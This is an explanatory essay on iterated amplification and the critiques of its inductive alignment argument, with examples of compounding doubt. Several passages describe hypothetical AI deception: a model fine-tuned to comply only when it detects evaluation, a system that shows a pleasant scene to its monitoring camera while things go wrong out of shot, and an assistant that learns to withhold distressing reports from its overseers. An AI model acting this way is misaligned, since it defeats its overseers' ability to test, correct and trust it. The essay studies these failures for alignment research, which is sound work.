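# Whether an inductive argument for AI alignment gives assurance when its steps cannot be verified

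## The inductive argument and what it means to check a step

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that people cannot do or judge without help. Paul Christiano developed it while at OpenAI, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported the first experiments. The method produces a series of models, each more capable than the one before. The hope is that every model keeps a property the first one had, roughly that it is trying to help the person using it.

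The argument for that hope works like a proof by induction. If the first model is aligned, and no round of training ever turns an aligned model into a misaligned one, then every model in the series is aligned, however long the series runs. The second premise is the problem, because nobody yet has a dependable way to examine a large trained model and establish that the round that produced it preserved alignment.

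### Amplify, distil, repeat

A learning system needs a training signal, which is some measure of how well it is doing. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Designing a transit system has no such signal, or none quick enough to learn from. Christiano and colleagues call tasks like this "beyond human scale" and assume that a person who can't do the whole task can still break it into smaller ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person splits the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and keeps splitting until the question is whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

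A smaller example, adapted from one of the tasks in the experiments, uses a map with 64 towns and too many roads for one person to take in. The person can see whether a road joins two given towns and can add up the legs of a trip. A first model, A[0], learns to answer whether a road joins two towns. Someone then asks for the shortest route between two towns that no single road joins. For each of the other 62 towns, the person asks copies of A[0] whether a road leads there from the start and whether another leads on to the destination. With the answers to these 124 questions, the person can find any two-road route. The person together with the copies is the amplified system.

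Distillation removes this extra work. A new model, A[1], trains on the original questions and the final answers until it can give a two-road answer directly. With copies of A[1], the person can find routes of up to four roads, and A[2] learns to give those answers. The person never has to do anything harder than compare sums of two numbers. Six rounds reach 64 roads, which is enough because a shortest route among 64 towns has at most 63.

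In the actual experiments, amplification and distillation ran side by side instead of in separate rounds, a hand-written program replaced the person, and an extra model learned to imitate that program's decisions. On five toy tasks, the method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. These results are decent evidence that the loop can build competence, but they are no evidence about motives, because the question of motives doesn't arise for a network that computes distances on a graph.

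Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) describes each round as a gain in ability followed by a loss. Amplification raises a system's ability from X to X + a, and the model distilled from it has ability X + a − d. A round is worth running only if a is larger than d. The safety argument also requires both steps to preserve alignment.

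### The argument written out

Stuart Armstrong, one of the early critics, puts the loop in a single line in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*: A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where H is the person. Writing Amp(A[n]) for the amplified system, the argument runs:

- A[0] is aligned.
- For every n, if A[n] is aligned, then Amp(A[n]) is aligned.
- For every n, if Amp(A[n]) is aligned, then the model A[n+1] distilled from it is aligned.
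- Therefore A[n] is aligned for every n.

The opening line is the base case. The next two lines form the inductive step, one for amplification and one for distillation. The amplification half is the claim that a well-meaning person with well-meaning assistants makes a well-meaning team. The distillation half is the claim that a model which learns to do what such a team does will also be well-meaning, usually on the condition that the team is capable enough to judge the model it is training. Critics attacked both halves as early as 2018.

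Here, "aligned" means intent aligned: an AI system is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. In Nguyen's example, an AI has to paint a wall for its owner, who wants it blue. The AI is intent aligned if its goal is to paint the wall whatever colour the owner wants, even if it wrongly guesses green or paints badly.

This is a minimal property, and Christiano chose it partly because of the kind of disaster he was worried about. Daniel Filan drew out the reasoning in a 2021 interview with him for the podcast AXRP. For a robot army to kill everyone, something would have to keep the process on track towards that end, since a series of random mistakes would not do it. Christiano wants to eliminate whatever would keep it on track. Ordinary mistakes would still be possible, but in a comment on Nguyen's summary he says that one can deal with those by making a well-intentioned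 system more competent, or by keeping it away from jobs where failure would be catastrophic.

The induction gives another reason. The argument needs a property that A[0] can have and A[50] can still have. "Gives correct answers" is a poor candidate because the questions get harder every round, and "understands what is good for people" is probably false of A[0]. A weak assistant and a very capable one can both try to help, at least in principle.

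The drawback is vagueness. Filan objected that a trained network is just a lot of numbers, with no guarantee that it divides into beliefs and desires, and Christiano agreed that talk of "trying" is shorthand. He instead offers a definition relative to an observer. An output counts as optimised for disaster if learning that the system chose it would make the observer think it more likely to lead to disaster. Two people with different background knowledge could then disagree about the same system and both be right. This is a little awkward for anyone who wants to verify alignment, because alignment then depends on the observer as well as the weights.

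### Three meanings of "inductive"

Mathematical induction is, despite its name, a form of deduction. It proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for the smallest one and proving that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. The second proof has to cover every n, and it isn't enough to check the step for the first thousand cases or to find it plausible in general.

Philosophers use "induction" in a different sense, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, describes as inference from the observed to the unobserved. An example is inferring that the next loaf of bread will nourish people because bread of the same sort has done so before. Such an inference can be reasonable even though, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* notes, its premises can be true and its conclusion false.

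In machine learning, an inductive bias is the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Suppose two models would both reproduce the amplified system's answers on every training question, but one is trying to help and the other gives those answers because doing so serves some other aim. Both fit the data equally well, so which one training produces depends on the method's inductive bias.

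The alignment argument has the form of a mathematical induction, but its inductive step has no proof, so any support for the step comes from observed cases and beliefs about inductive bias. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) report such cases in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a model a persona or belief, then trained a chain of models, each on the previous one's outputs, to see whether the trait grew. It rarely did, and when it did, the models generally became less coherent. However, the trait could grow reliably when they kept training the same model to prefer its own outputs, though not when they started each cycle from a fresh model.

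For iterated amplification, this evidence is encouraging about distillation but doesn't test amplification, the other half of the step, because no person was combining the work of many copies. Expecting the same result from a much more capable chain is also a generalization from past cases, which doesn't prove that the next case will be like them. Mathematical induction is a valid form of reasoning, but the claim that each round preserves alignment is empirical, and a small doubt about it recurs at every round.

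### What it would take to check a round

Direct verification means establishing that a particular trained model is aligned by examining that model. Inferring alignment from how the model was made, or from how related models turned out, is not direct verification, however good the inference. The distinction hardly matters in the road map example, because anyone with the true distances can test A[6] against them, but there are three reasons it matters for the systems people worry about.

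The new model may know more than the people checking it. In the Filan interview, Christiano gives the example of an AI that drafts an infrastructure bill. A person, or even a thousand people, would struggle to say which of two drafts is better. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) says that any oversight method must stay reliable when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review, and adds that even truthful evidence can mislead through its framing.

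The natural remedy is to let earlier models help with the checking, which Christiano calls a "gradual inductive process". The induction permits this, because the inductive step may assume that A[n] is aligned when Amp(A[n]) judges A[n+1]. But it is much weaker as an independent check on the series, because if round three goes wrong, the checkers at rounds four, five and six are wrong too. It is also largely untried outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using such oversight protocols in production.

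Behavioural testing has a separate difficulty, because good behaviour in a test fits more than one motive. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identification. Two hypotheses about a model are equivalent under a test if they predict the same distribution of results. If the model can detect any sign that it is being tested, the hypothesis that it always complies and the hypothesis that it complies only under test can be equivalent, and no analysis of the results will then tell them apart. He built a small example by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, to comply when a prompt carried explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently when it didn't.

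This shows that such models can exist, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces them. Santos-Grueiro also notes that tests remain informative about behaviour in the conditions tested. But tests can also miss a failure because it is rare. Christiano imagines a system that works well except that in one of every quadrillion decisions it tries to kill everyone, which no feasible number of trials would reveal.

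The remaining option is to look inside the network. Christiano imagines an AI that builds a pleasant village in front of the camera people use to watch it, while everything out of shot goes badly. The network must somewhere represent what lies out of shot, and a good enough tool could find that representation. In 2021 he thought most existing tools amounted to changing the input and watching the output. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes understanding and verifying the inner workings of powerful systems as becoming "increasingly intractable". The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano went after OpenAI, has a research plan that would in principle let people describe the algorithms inside a model during training and flag deception, if all its ingredients work as hoped. Researchers can read parts of a network, but reading enough of one to certify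 its motives is much harder.

### False, unproved, untestable

Complaints that the inductive step "cannot be verified" tend to run together three quite different defects.

The inductive step is false if an aligned A[n] leads to a misaligned A[n+1] for even one n. An old false proof that all horses are the same colour shows how a single failure can ruin the argument. Any single horse is the same colour as itself. If any n horses share a colour, then in a group of n + 1 horses the first n share a colour and so do the last n. Some horses belong to both sets, so all n + 1 must match. This step works for every n except 1, but the conclusion is still false, because with two horses the two sets have no horse in common.

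The step is unproved, meaning that nobody has derived it, and Christiano never presented it as proved. In *Prize for probable problems*, a call for objections to his approach, he wrote that he did not have a solution yet and hoped for one that "knowably works under extremely pessimistic assumptions". An unproved step may well be true, and there may be good evidence for it.

A step is untestable if no test anyone can run is more likely to give a particular result when the step holds than when it fails. Calling a step untestable is a much stronger complaint than calling it unverifiable, and proofs that verification is impossible don't by themselves establish it. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive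 the next modification. The proof rests on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for all programs. Some individual programs can still be checked. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops will clearly stop. Gumbau Mezquita allows that one fixed system at one moment may be verifiable, and the designers of a training scheme choose which systems to build. He also proves that any limited checking scheme that accepts correct evidence can be fooled by some sequence of systems, but this doesn't show whether a given training process is likely to produce such a sequence.

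Testability can also change along the series. Experimenters can test a round directly when the models are small and the right answers are known, but may lose that ability once the models begin to surpass them. So the step could be testable at n = 2 and untestable at n = 20, which is awkward for an argument that treats every n alike.

### The question and the two answers

Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A chatbot that recommends films needs less assurance than a system running a power grid. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets this standard. Some of that evidence may concern the system's development, as it does for aircraft software. Such an argument is easier to outline than to complete. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that researchers have published an outline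 of a safety case for containing AI systems that may be misaligned, but that nobody has yet demonstrated one.

The question is how much assurance the induction gives about a late model in the series, such as A[10], if nobody can directly verify any of the rounds that led to it.

On one view, the inductive argument gives some assurance even if its steps cannot be verified. It breaks the claim that a system beyond human judgement is aligned, which is too large to assess directly, into smaller claims about a first model, about teams of models, and about what training does to them. Theory may help assess one of these claims, facts about inductive bias another, and experiments with small models a third. This evidence would not verify any round of the induction, but people rely on structures they have never fully tested, and they can use the induction to identify which evidence they need and where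 it is missing. On this view, confidence in A[10] should rise and fall with that evidence.

On the other view, the induction adds no assurance of its own. An induction extends confidence from one case to the next, but here nobody can confirm that any round preserved alignment. The claim that A[10] is aligned therefore rests on the claim that training preserves alignment, which is the claim in doubt, and repeating it ten times doesn't support it. The theory and the experiments provide the same evidence with or without the induction, and presenting them as a proof only makes the conclusion look better supported than it is.

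## The 2018 dispute over passing alignment on by induction

In 2018, when Christiano was asking for the strongest objections anyone could find, critics first argued in detail that the induction adds nothing. Two of the most thorough were Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. Armstrong asked which property could pass from one model to the next. Yudkowsky asked whether any such property would survive in a large bureaucracy of assistants, or in a model's imperfect copy of one. Christiano answered both and agreed with much of what they said.

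### Alignment that depends on weakness

Armstrong pointed out in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that alignment is usually conditional. A spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it has no influence over who sends or receives messages. A box-moving robot might be aligned as long as it can't plan more than sixteen moves ahead. If either gains more power, its past good behaviour is poor evidence of how it will behave.

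To make this precise, Armstrong writes T[n] for the tasks that A[n] will attempt and P[n] for the policies it can choose among, which stand in for its power. "Preserving alignment" could then mean two things:

- Whenever A[n] is aligned on its tasks T[n] with its policies P[n], the next model is aligned on those same tasks with those same policies.
- Whenever A[n] is aligned in that sense, the next model is aligned on its own tasks, T[n+1], with its own policies, P[n+1].

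Armstrong thinks some process could probably keep a new model aligned on its predecessor's tasks. But the method works only if the new model is aligned on its own tasks, where it has a wider range of options.

He put the point more bluntly in September 2018, after a discussion with Christiano. A[n] may be "nice" only because it lacks power, or because it hasn't thought of certain policies. In that case its niceness is no reason to expect A[n+1] to be nice.

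One commenter imagined an AI whose only defect is that it doesn't care how much energy it uses, and supposed that each round multiplies its consumption by ten. A[0] uses one watt. A[10] uses ten gigawatts, about as much as ten large power stations produce, and A[19] would need ten billion gigawatts. The defect is present from A[0], but nobody has any reason to notice it at one watt.

This objection is to the form of the argument. An induction needs the same property in its premises and its conclusion, but "aligned at its present level of power" is a different property for every model in the series. Better evidence about training wouldn't fix that, so the proposer has to name a property that stays the same across the series.

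### A property strong enough to pass on

According to Armstrong, Christiano said that an aligned system, in his sense, takes no unaligned actions and also judges the decisions of more capable systems in a way that preserves alignment, preserves the preservation of alignment, and so on without end. Armstrong accepted that this property carries through the inductive step.

Mathematicians often fix a failed induction in the same way, by proving something stronger than they first wanted. Suppose they want to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. Knowing only that this sum is some square is not enough to show that adding the next odd number gives another. Knowing that the sum is n² is enough, because the next odd number is 2n + 1 and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

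A stronger claim also needs a stronger base case. This is still trivial to prove for the odd numbers, since 1 = 1², but it is much harder for alignment. Roughly, a system has Christiano's property if it takes no unaligned actions and every successor it approves also has the property. If each new model needs its predecessor's approval, the inductive step follows from the definition and needs no evidence. But the base case now covers A[0], the successors A[0] would approve, the successors those would approve, and so on to the end of the series. Proving the base case would therefore already show that A[50] is aligned.

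Armstrong's own complaint was similar. He found it plausible that one nice system could check whether another is nice, but much less intuitive that people could ensure at the start that A[0] would judge its successors well and that those successors would judge theirs well.

The argument isn't empty if A[0] has a feature that people can recognise without tracing A[0]'s descendants and that makes the later models turn out well. Christiano proposed corrigibility. A commenter on *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* explained that a corrigible system tries to help its user and keep the user in control. The hope was that a model could learn corrigibility more easily than human values, and that small errors in learning it would do less damage. The same commenter warned that this hope might prove false. Still, whether corrigibility in A[0] leads to corrigibility in A[10] is an empirical question,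 so an argument that depends on the answer isn't circular.

### Armstrong's four outcomes

Armstrong doubted that any concept would do the job. For whatever concept of alignment a person and A[0] might share, he expected one of four outcomes:

- The concept doesn't carry through the step. Niceness that depends on weakness is an example.
- The concept already contains the whole of a "friendly" utility function, meaning a complete and correct ranking of outcomes by how good they are for people. The induction then works but does nothing, because A[0] already had everything that the later models were supposed to inherit.
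- The concept carries through and the induction does some work, but the concept is too narrow. A rule against altering log files, for example, might pass down a long line of models and leave the rest of their behaviour open.
- The concept carries through, the induction does some work, and the result is friendly, but only one or two steps are needed.

He thought the last outcome was less likely than the other three. When a reader asked what it would look like, he described a utility function that would be friendly once people had solved a handful of specific problems. People might then build a few levels of higher intelligence, under physical or motivational constraints, to solve them. This matches a concession in his earlier critique, where he said he would have written a very different post if supporters had presented the method as a way to amplify human abilities moderately, perhaps no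 further than A[10], with safety measures that didn't have to work beyond that point.

The second outcome is the clearest form of the view that the induction adds nothing. Eric Langlois made a similar argument in a comment on *Prize for probable problems*. He argued that if the last model in the series is aligned with a person, it must contain that person's values in some form, and so must every model before it. Distillation must therefore be able to preserve those values, so it seems simpler to distil them directly from the person and skip the amplification. Another commenter replied that the early models were meant to contain only corrigibility, not anyone's values. Langlois answered that the argument works just as well with corrigibility in place of values.

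The reply was that distillation starts from a powerful aligned system. If anyone can produce an aligned model without starting from a more powerful system, amplification is unnecessary. Amplification is therefore useful only if a more capable overseer makes it easier to train an aligned model, and logic alone can't settle whether it does.

A commenter on Armstrong's own post argued that the four outcomes look exhaustive if every model maximises some simple utility function, but that the early models needn't do that. A[0] could want to help people, recognise that it doesn't know how best to do so, ask for feedback and defer to them. After deferring for many rounds, such a system might learn what is good for people and begin to act on it. The commenter had no strong view of what would happen but found it plausible that the induction would succeed and would "have 'actually mattered'".

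This is a good answer to the objection that A[0] must already contain everything, since a system can defer to people without knowing what is good for them, but it gives no evidence that the deference will last. Vaniver (2018), in *My confusions with Paul's agenda*, thought it probably wouldn't. He took Christiano to be arguing that a partly corrigible system will want a more corrigible successor, so that small errors shrink from round to round. Vaniver expected the errors to grow, because a system that lacks the true spirit of corrigibility may tolerate people modifying it but can't help them aim for something it doesn't understand.

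Vaniver also described how an early error could become permanent. An assistant might learn from its overseer's ratings to leave out distressing information. Distillation would then build this habit into every later model, and the overseers who might have caught the problem would never receive the reports that reveal it. Neither Vaniver nor Christiano had measurements. They disagreed about whether a premise is true, and experiments could in principle provide evidence about it.

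### A whole that none of its parts understands

Armstrong had no real objection to distillation, which he regarded as an empirical matter. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, attacked both amplification and distillation. The published version includes Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

Yudkowsky first criticized amplification, using a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who knows only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the replies read like a Chinese speaker's. Searle argued from this case that the system doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system can understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't, so if the system orders dinner, that person can't make the order reflect their own taste in food.

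An amplified system could have the same structure. Christiano had described people who each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". If good people each operate one small part of a computation that none of them understands, it isn't obvious how their goodness would affect the result. Letting them depart from the rules doesn't help, because they can't tell which departures would do good.

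Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a mathematical technique for training neural networks. He considered workers who start the day knowing arithmetic and can reach algebra by the evening, and asked how any number of them could invent the technique without blindly running a program that understands it for them. The road map example doesn't raise this problem, because the person at the top knows what a route is and why the one with the shortest total length is the right answer.

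Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view misalignment is "the result of specific optimization pressures in the system". An optimisation pressure is any process that searches through possibilities and keeps the ones that score best. For example, a bureaucracy that kept whichever messages its workers approved of most would eventually select messages that manipulate them. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. He accepted that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, in which case "we're back to square one".

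Aligned parts do not always make an aligned whole, so the composition objection defeats any version of the induction that assumes they do. Christiano's version instead makes the narrower assumption that amplification introduces no harmful optimisation. This makes the argument valid again, and the remaining dispute is whether anyone can make the assumption true at every round.

In 2018, a commenter accused Christiano of claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment. Christiano answered that removing it was only a goal, and listed pressures that he was still struggling with. People in the system might optimise deliberately in order to stay competitive, and might not be able to align what they produce. Ideas might spread through the group because they are good at spreading. The human behaviour that the models copy might itself sometimes turn to harmful ends. Since removing these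 pressures was still a research goal, his reply doesn't give a reason to be confident that A[10] is aligned.

Langlois stated the composition worry more technically, and Christiano awarded him $3,000 for it, as *Prize for probable problems* records. One proposed defence was to let each worker see only a small piece of any input, so that no single message could corrupt them. Langlois argued that a network of such workers would probably still be Turing complete, meaning that with the right input it could run any program. An attacker could then control the network's output without corrupting any worker. Restricting what workers see might make this harder to catch, since no worker would see enough of the input to recognise an attack.

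How serious this is depends on how finely people have to divide the work. One commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* thought large teams of scientists working for a week each could plausibly reproduce any human intellectual progress, but he was far more doubtful about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each. A week is long enough to absorb what others have found and add to it, but in ten minutes a scientist can do little more than follow instructions.

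### Copies that are not exact

Yudkowsky's objection to distillation started from a feature of the proposal he liked, which is that an exact imitation of a person has exactly that person's alignment. This avoids a difficulty he called "X-and-only-X". Suppose someone trains an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether a program solves the cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Training rewards what people can test, so it leaves room for hidden behavior. An exact imitation of a decent person would have no hidden behavior that the person lacked.

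But real copies are imperfect, and Yudkowsky argued that whether the guarantee holds depends on how they are imperfect. If the copy behaves exactly like Paul Christiano with five fewer IQ points, and people know this for certain, the guarantee mostly holds. If the copy's outputs are only close to his by some numerical measure, a clever adversary could probably hide something harmful in the difference. If the copy is only good enough that a human judge can't tell it from a person, the guarantee no longer holds, because the copy could contain anything the judge can't detect.

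Exact imitation is also difficult. Yudkowsky pointed out that playing Go enough like the historical master Shusaku to fool a scholar takes more skill than beating Shusaku. An AI able to imitate people precisely might therefore have to be more capable than people, and someone would have to align that AI first. With iteration, A[2] imitates a system built from copies of A[1], which is itself an imitation, so any goodness that survives the first round of imperfect copying has to survive further rounds.

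These objections deny the premise that distillation reliably does what the inductive step needs, without disputing the logic of the induction. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He expected the imitations to "mess up all over the place", and wanted to set things up so that a less capable copy would still be aligned.

### What Christiano was relying on

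He was relying on solutions to two further problems, which he called informed oversight and reliability.

Informed oversight means that whoever trains a model can tell what the model knows about the consequences of its own actions. If the model chose an action for a bad side effect, the overseer should be able to tell. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why this is difficult even for an overseer who is smarter than the model. The model produces an output y and receives a reward B(y), which is the overseer's estimate of the output's true value, U(y). Rewards encourage good work only if the model can't foresee where the estimate will be wrong. For example, a model trained to paint original pictures may knowingly copy an obscure painting that the overseer doesn't recognize, even if the overseer knows far more about art. Christiano hoped to solve this by letting the overseer see the model's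 reasoning, for example with a second model that shares its weights and produces explanations.

Reliability means that the model never fails catastrophically, even on inputs too unusual to have come up in training. Christiano had three techniques in mind for achieving this. Adversarial training uses another system to search for inputs that cause catastrophic failure, then trains the model on them. Verification tries to prove that no such input exists. Transparency means looking inside the model to see when it would behave differently.

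None of the three was close to sufficient. Christiano illustrated the problem with adversarial training by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The twentieth then takes twelve days and the thirtieth takes thirty-four years. The system will face many more situations in the world than any search can cover. Verification requires a precise definition of disaster, which nobody has. An earlier idea was to train a huge collection of models and compare their answers. Yudkowsky objected that this could make the system a million times slower. Christiano replied that even a tenfold slowdown would be almost hopeless and that he had already become pessimistic about the idea.

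Christiano's case depended on achieving informed oversight and reliability as well as on the induction. He wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". *Prize for probable problems* lists both among the obstacles that he thought might make his approach fail entirely.

The solutions to oversight and reliability also depend on the induction. Christiano noted that both need an overseer smarter than the model in training, which he hoped to get from amplification and the induction. The inductive step permits this, but it means the induction can't provide evidence that oversight and reliability work, because it assumes they do. It can't make anyone more confident in A[10] than they already are that both hold at all ten rounds, and even small failure rates compound over those rounds.

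Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange in his alignment research newsletter, was most worried about whether people can divide up important tasks and about imperfect imitation. A comment on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* quotes him as somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if interpretability tools become strong, but much less optimistic if they don't.

### Whether repetition does any work

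Yudkowsky argued in a follow-up exchange that even if people solved both problems, the induction would still contribute nothing. He compared it to making an aeroplane by building birds, combining the birds into a platform and then combining platforms until something can carry passengers. People don't do this, because whether they can build an aeroplane depends on how well they understand aerodynamics. In the same way, he argued, people who could inspect each small piece of reasoning and know that the pieces would add up to an aligned intelligence would know enough to build one directly.

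Christiano compared alignment to encryption software. It takes effort to get an encryption library working, and the first attempts to scale it up expose mistakes. After that, people can raise its security settings as computers get faster without redesigning it. He put the chance that alignment will scale this way at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky put it at less than 10%. If alignment doesn't scale this way, he thought continued work at each stage might still be enough.

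The encryption comparison shows how repeating the same round could help. If a round works for reasons that don't depend on the size of the model, then evidence from small models also applies to large ones, and nobody needs a separate argument for A[10]. But cryptographers have spent decades studying how the computation needed for known attacks grows as keys get longer. Alignment researchers had nothing like that for a round of training, so they had to assume that the round would keep working on larger models. A chance of a little over one in three is high enough to justify pursuing a research programme, but too low to justify trusting its tenth model.

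### What they have written since

In the 2018 discussion, Christiano guessed that within one or two years people would be able to show how to break a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces that nobody performs blindly. Two years later, a reader of *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* asked whether this had happened. Christiano answered "I think not". He said that progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped, and that the physics questions then under study were easier than the original example. This doesn't show that the tasks can't be divided, but it is mild evidence against the amplification half of the step, because the test he had proposed to settle the matter had not succeeded by the time he predicted.

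By 2022 the two conditions had become a common way to divide up the alignment problem. In Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler splits the problem into overseeing a system's actions and avoiding catastrophic failures. He credits the split to Christiano's later essay on low-stakes alignment, the case where no single mistake is a disaster and only oversight remains to be solved.

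That December, Christiano used much the same division in a discussion with Gabriel Alfour, published by Alfour's AI safety company, Conjecture. He described a planning AI that learns from people's evaluations of a random sample of its decisions, with other AI systems helping the evaluators. If the evaluations are good enough that any action the AI knows to be bad would get a low score, training should favour a model that tries to produce good actions. He named two main ways this could fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, or the model might score well only to pursue other aims later. These are failures of informed oversight and reliability, respectively. This simplified account doesn't use induction over rounds.

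The composition objection came up again when Alfour worried that people might align each AI system and then see it become part of a larger system that nobody had aligned. According to Conjecture, Christiano agreed in principle that a model working with something as simple as pencil and paper can carry out kinds of thinking that don't occur inside the model itself. The combination could set out to disempower everyone "without having any kind of internal representation of that fact". A tool that reads only the model's internals would then miss the danger. Christiano responded that overseers evaluate a plan's consequences, including its effects on any larger system the AI builds or joins, and he asked Alfour why those evaluations would miss such effects. Alfour answered that consequences become harder to see as systems grow more complex.

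## How doubt adds up over ten unchecked rounds

Yudkowsky's composition objection was that a round can fail even if everyone taking part in it means well. A different objection is that even if each round will probably work, small doubts compound over many rounds, so a long induction should give very little assurance.

Whether this is right depends on how the doubts are related, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chain of ten rounds runs from A[0] to A[10], A[0] is certainly aligned, and nobody can directly verify any later model. The probabilities for this chain only illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates for any real system.

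### Ten small doubts

Suppose that each round has a probability p of turning an aligned model into a misaligned one, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, and that a misaligned model never recovers. The chance that A[10] is aligned is (1 − p)¹⁰. With p = 0.001, this is 0.990. The chance falls to 0.905 after 100 rounds and 0.37 after 1,000. At this level of doubt, compounding is a minor problem over ten rounds but a serious one over a thousand.

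That calculation treats the rounds as independent. A cruder rule works without that assumption. The chance that at least one round fails is never more than the sum of the rounds' separate chances of failing. The sum can be too high because it counts a case twice if two rounds fail in it. If each round has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of any failure in ten rounds is at most 0.01, however the failures are related. For 1,000 rounds the limit is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

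Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both rules to a seven-component part of an argument that an AI system can't add much to the risk of cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the whole part, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component, whether they multiplied the confidences or added up the doubts. (They describe the sum as exact when the doubts are independent, but it is actually exact when no two components can both be wrong.) By the same arithmetic, ten rounds would need about 99.5% each. Barrett and colleagues expect such figures to be very hard to reach for claims that rest on judgements about the future. That difficulty is a better objection to the induction than the number of rounds, because ten rounds at 99.9% each would still give about 99% overall, but nobody knows how to become 99.9% sure of an unchecked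 round.

Cutting the number of rounds doesn't necessarily help, because each remaining round then has to span a larger gap in capability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled this trade-off in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. In their chain, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a model trying to evade it, and rate the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step.

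An example with invented ratings shows what the formula implies. Suppose an overseer wins 99% of games against an evader of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either player. The target is an evader 1,200 points above the first overseer. In a single step, the overseer has a 9% chance of winning. If the gap is split into seven equal steps, the chance of winning all seven is 83%. With twenty steps it falls to 75%, because by then each extra step makes the others only slightly easier while adding another chance to fail. So a longer chain can be much safer than a short one, up to a point. But if the evader has the advantage at equal ability, a single step appears to be best.

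The games that Engels and colleagues ran gave less encouraging results. For a target 400 points above the first overseer, and with the best number of steps, they estimated success rates of 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company, 10.0% at spotting backdoors in code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debates, where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The experiments used models available in early 2025, which were prompted to play their roles. They also tested only single steps, and Engels and colleagues calculated the results for chains by multiplication. They acknowledge that in real oversight the steps may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or shrink.

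### Ten rounds that share one doubt

Doubts about training rounds are unlikely to be independent. Someone who trusts round three probably trusts round eight for the same reason, such as a theory of what distillation does to a model's motives. Suppose this theory is 90% likely to be true, that each round has a 0.001 chance of failing if it is true, and that the chain gets no credit if it is false. The chance that A[10] is aligned is then 0.9 × 0.999^10, or about 0.89.

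Applying the same doubts one round at a time gives a confidence of 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.899, in any single round. Multiplying ten of these together gives 0.35, but that figure is wrong because it counts the possibility that the theory is false ten times. The sum rule doesn't help either, since ten doubts of about 0.101 add up to more than 1.

The chance that all ten rounds work is the product of each round's chance of working given that all the earlier ones did. If a false theory would always ruin round one, that round has a 0.899 chance of working. But if round one works, the theory is true, so every later round has a 0.999 chance, and the product is again 0.89.

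Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes this error in a political forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had passed four, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the last two, while Silver's method implied 25%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the later stages should get higher probabilities. Yudkowsky adds that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Someone who never assigns more than 95% to a single round can't assign more than 60% to the whole ten-round chain, however strong the evidence.

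Some readers of his post disliked the name because breaking an event into stages isn't a fallacy in itself. One quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who said its best forecasters did this constantly. These readers seem right. The compounding objection is sound when its probabilities are conditional on the earlier rounds, but it often fails because they aren't.

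No amount of care over individual rounds can remove shared doubt. If engineers reduced p from 0.001 to zero, confidence in A[10] would rise only from 0.89 to 0.90. Raising it further would require learning more about the theory.

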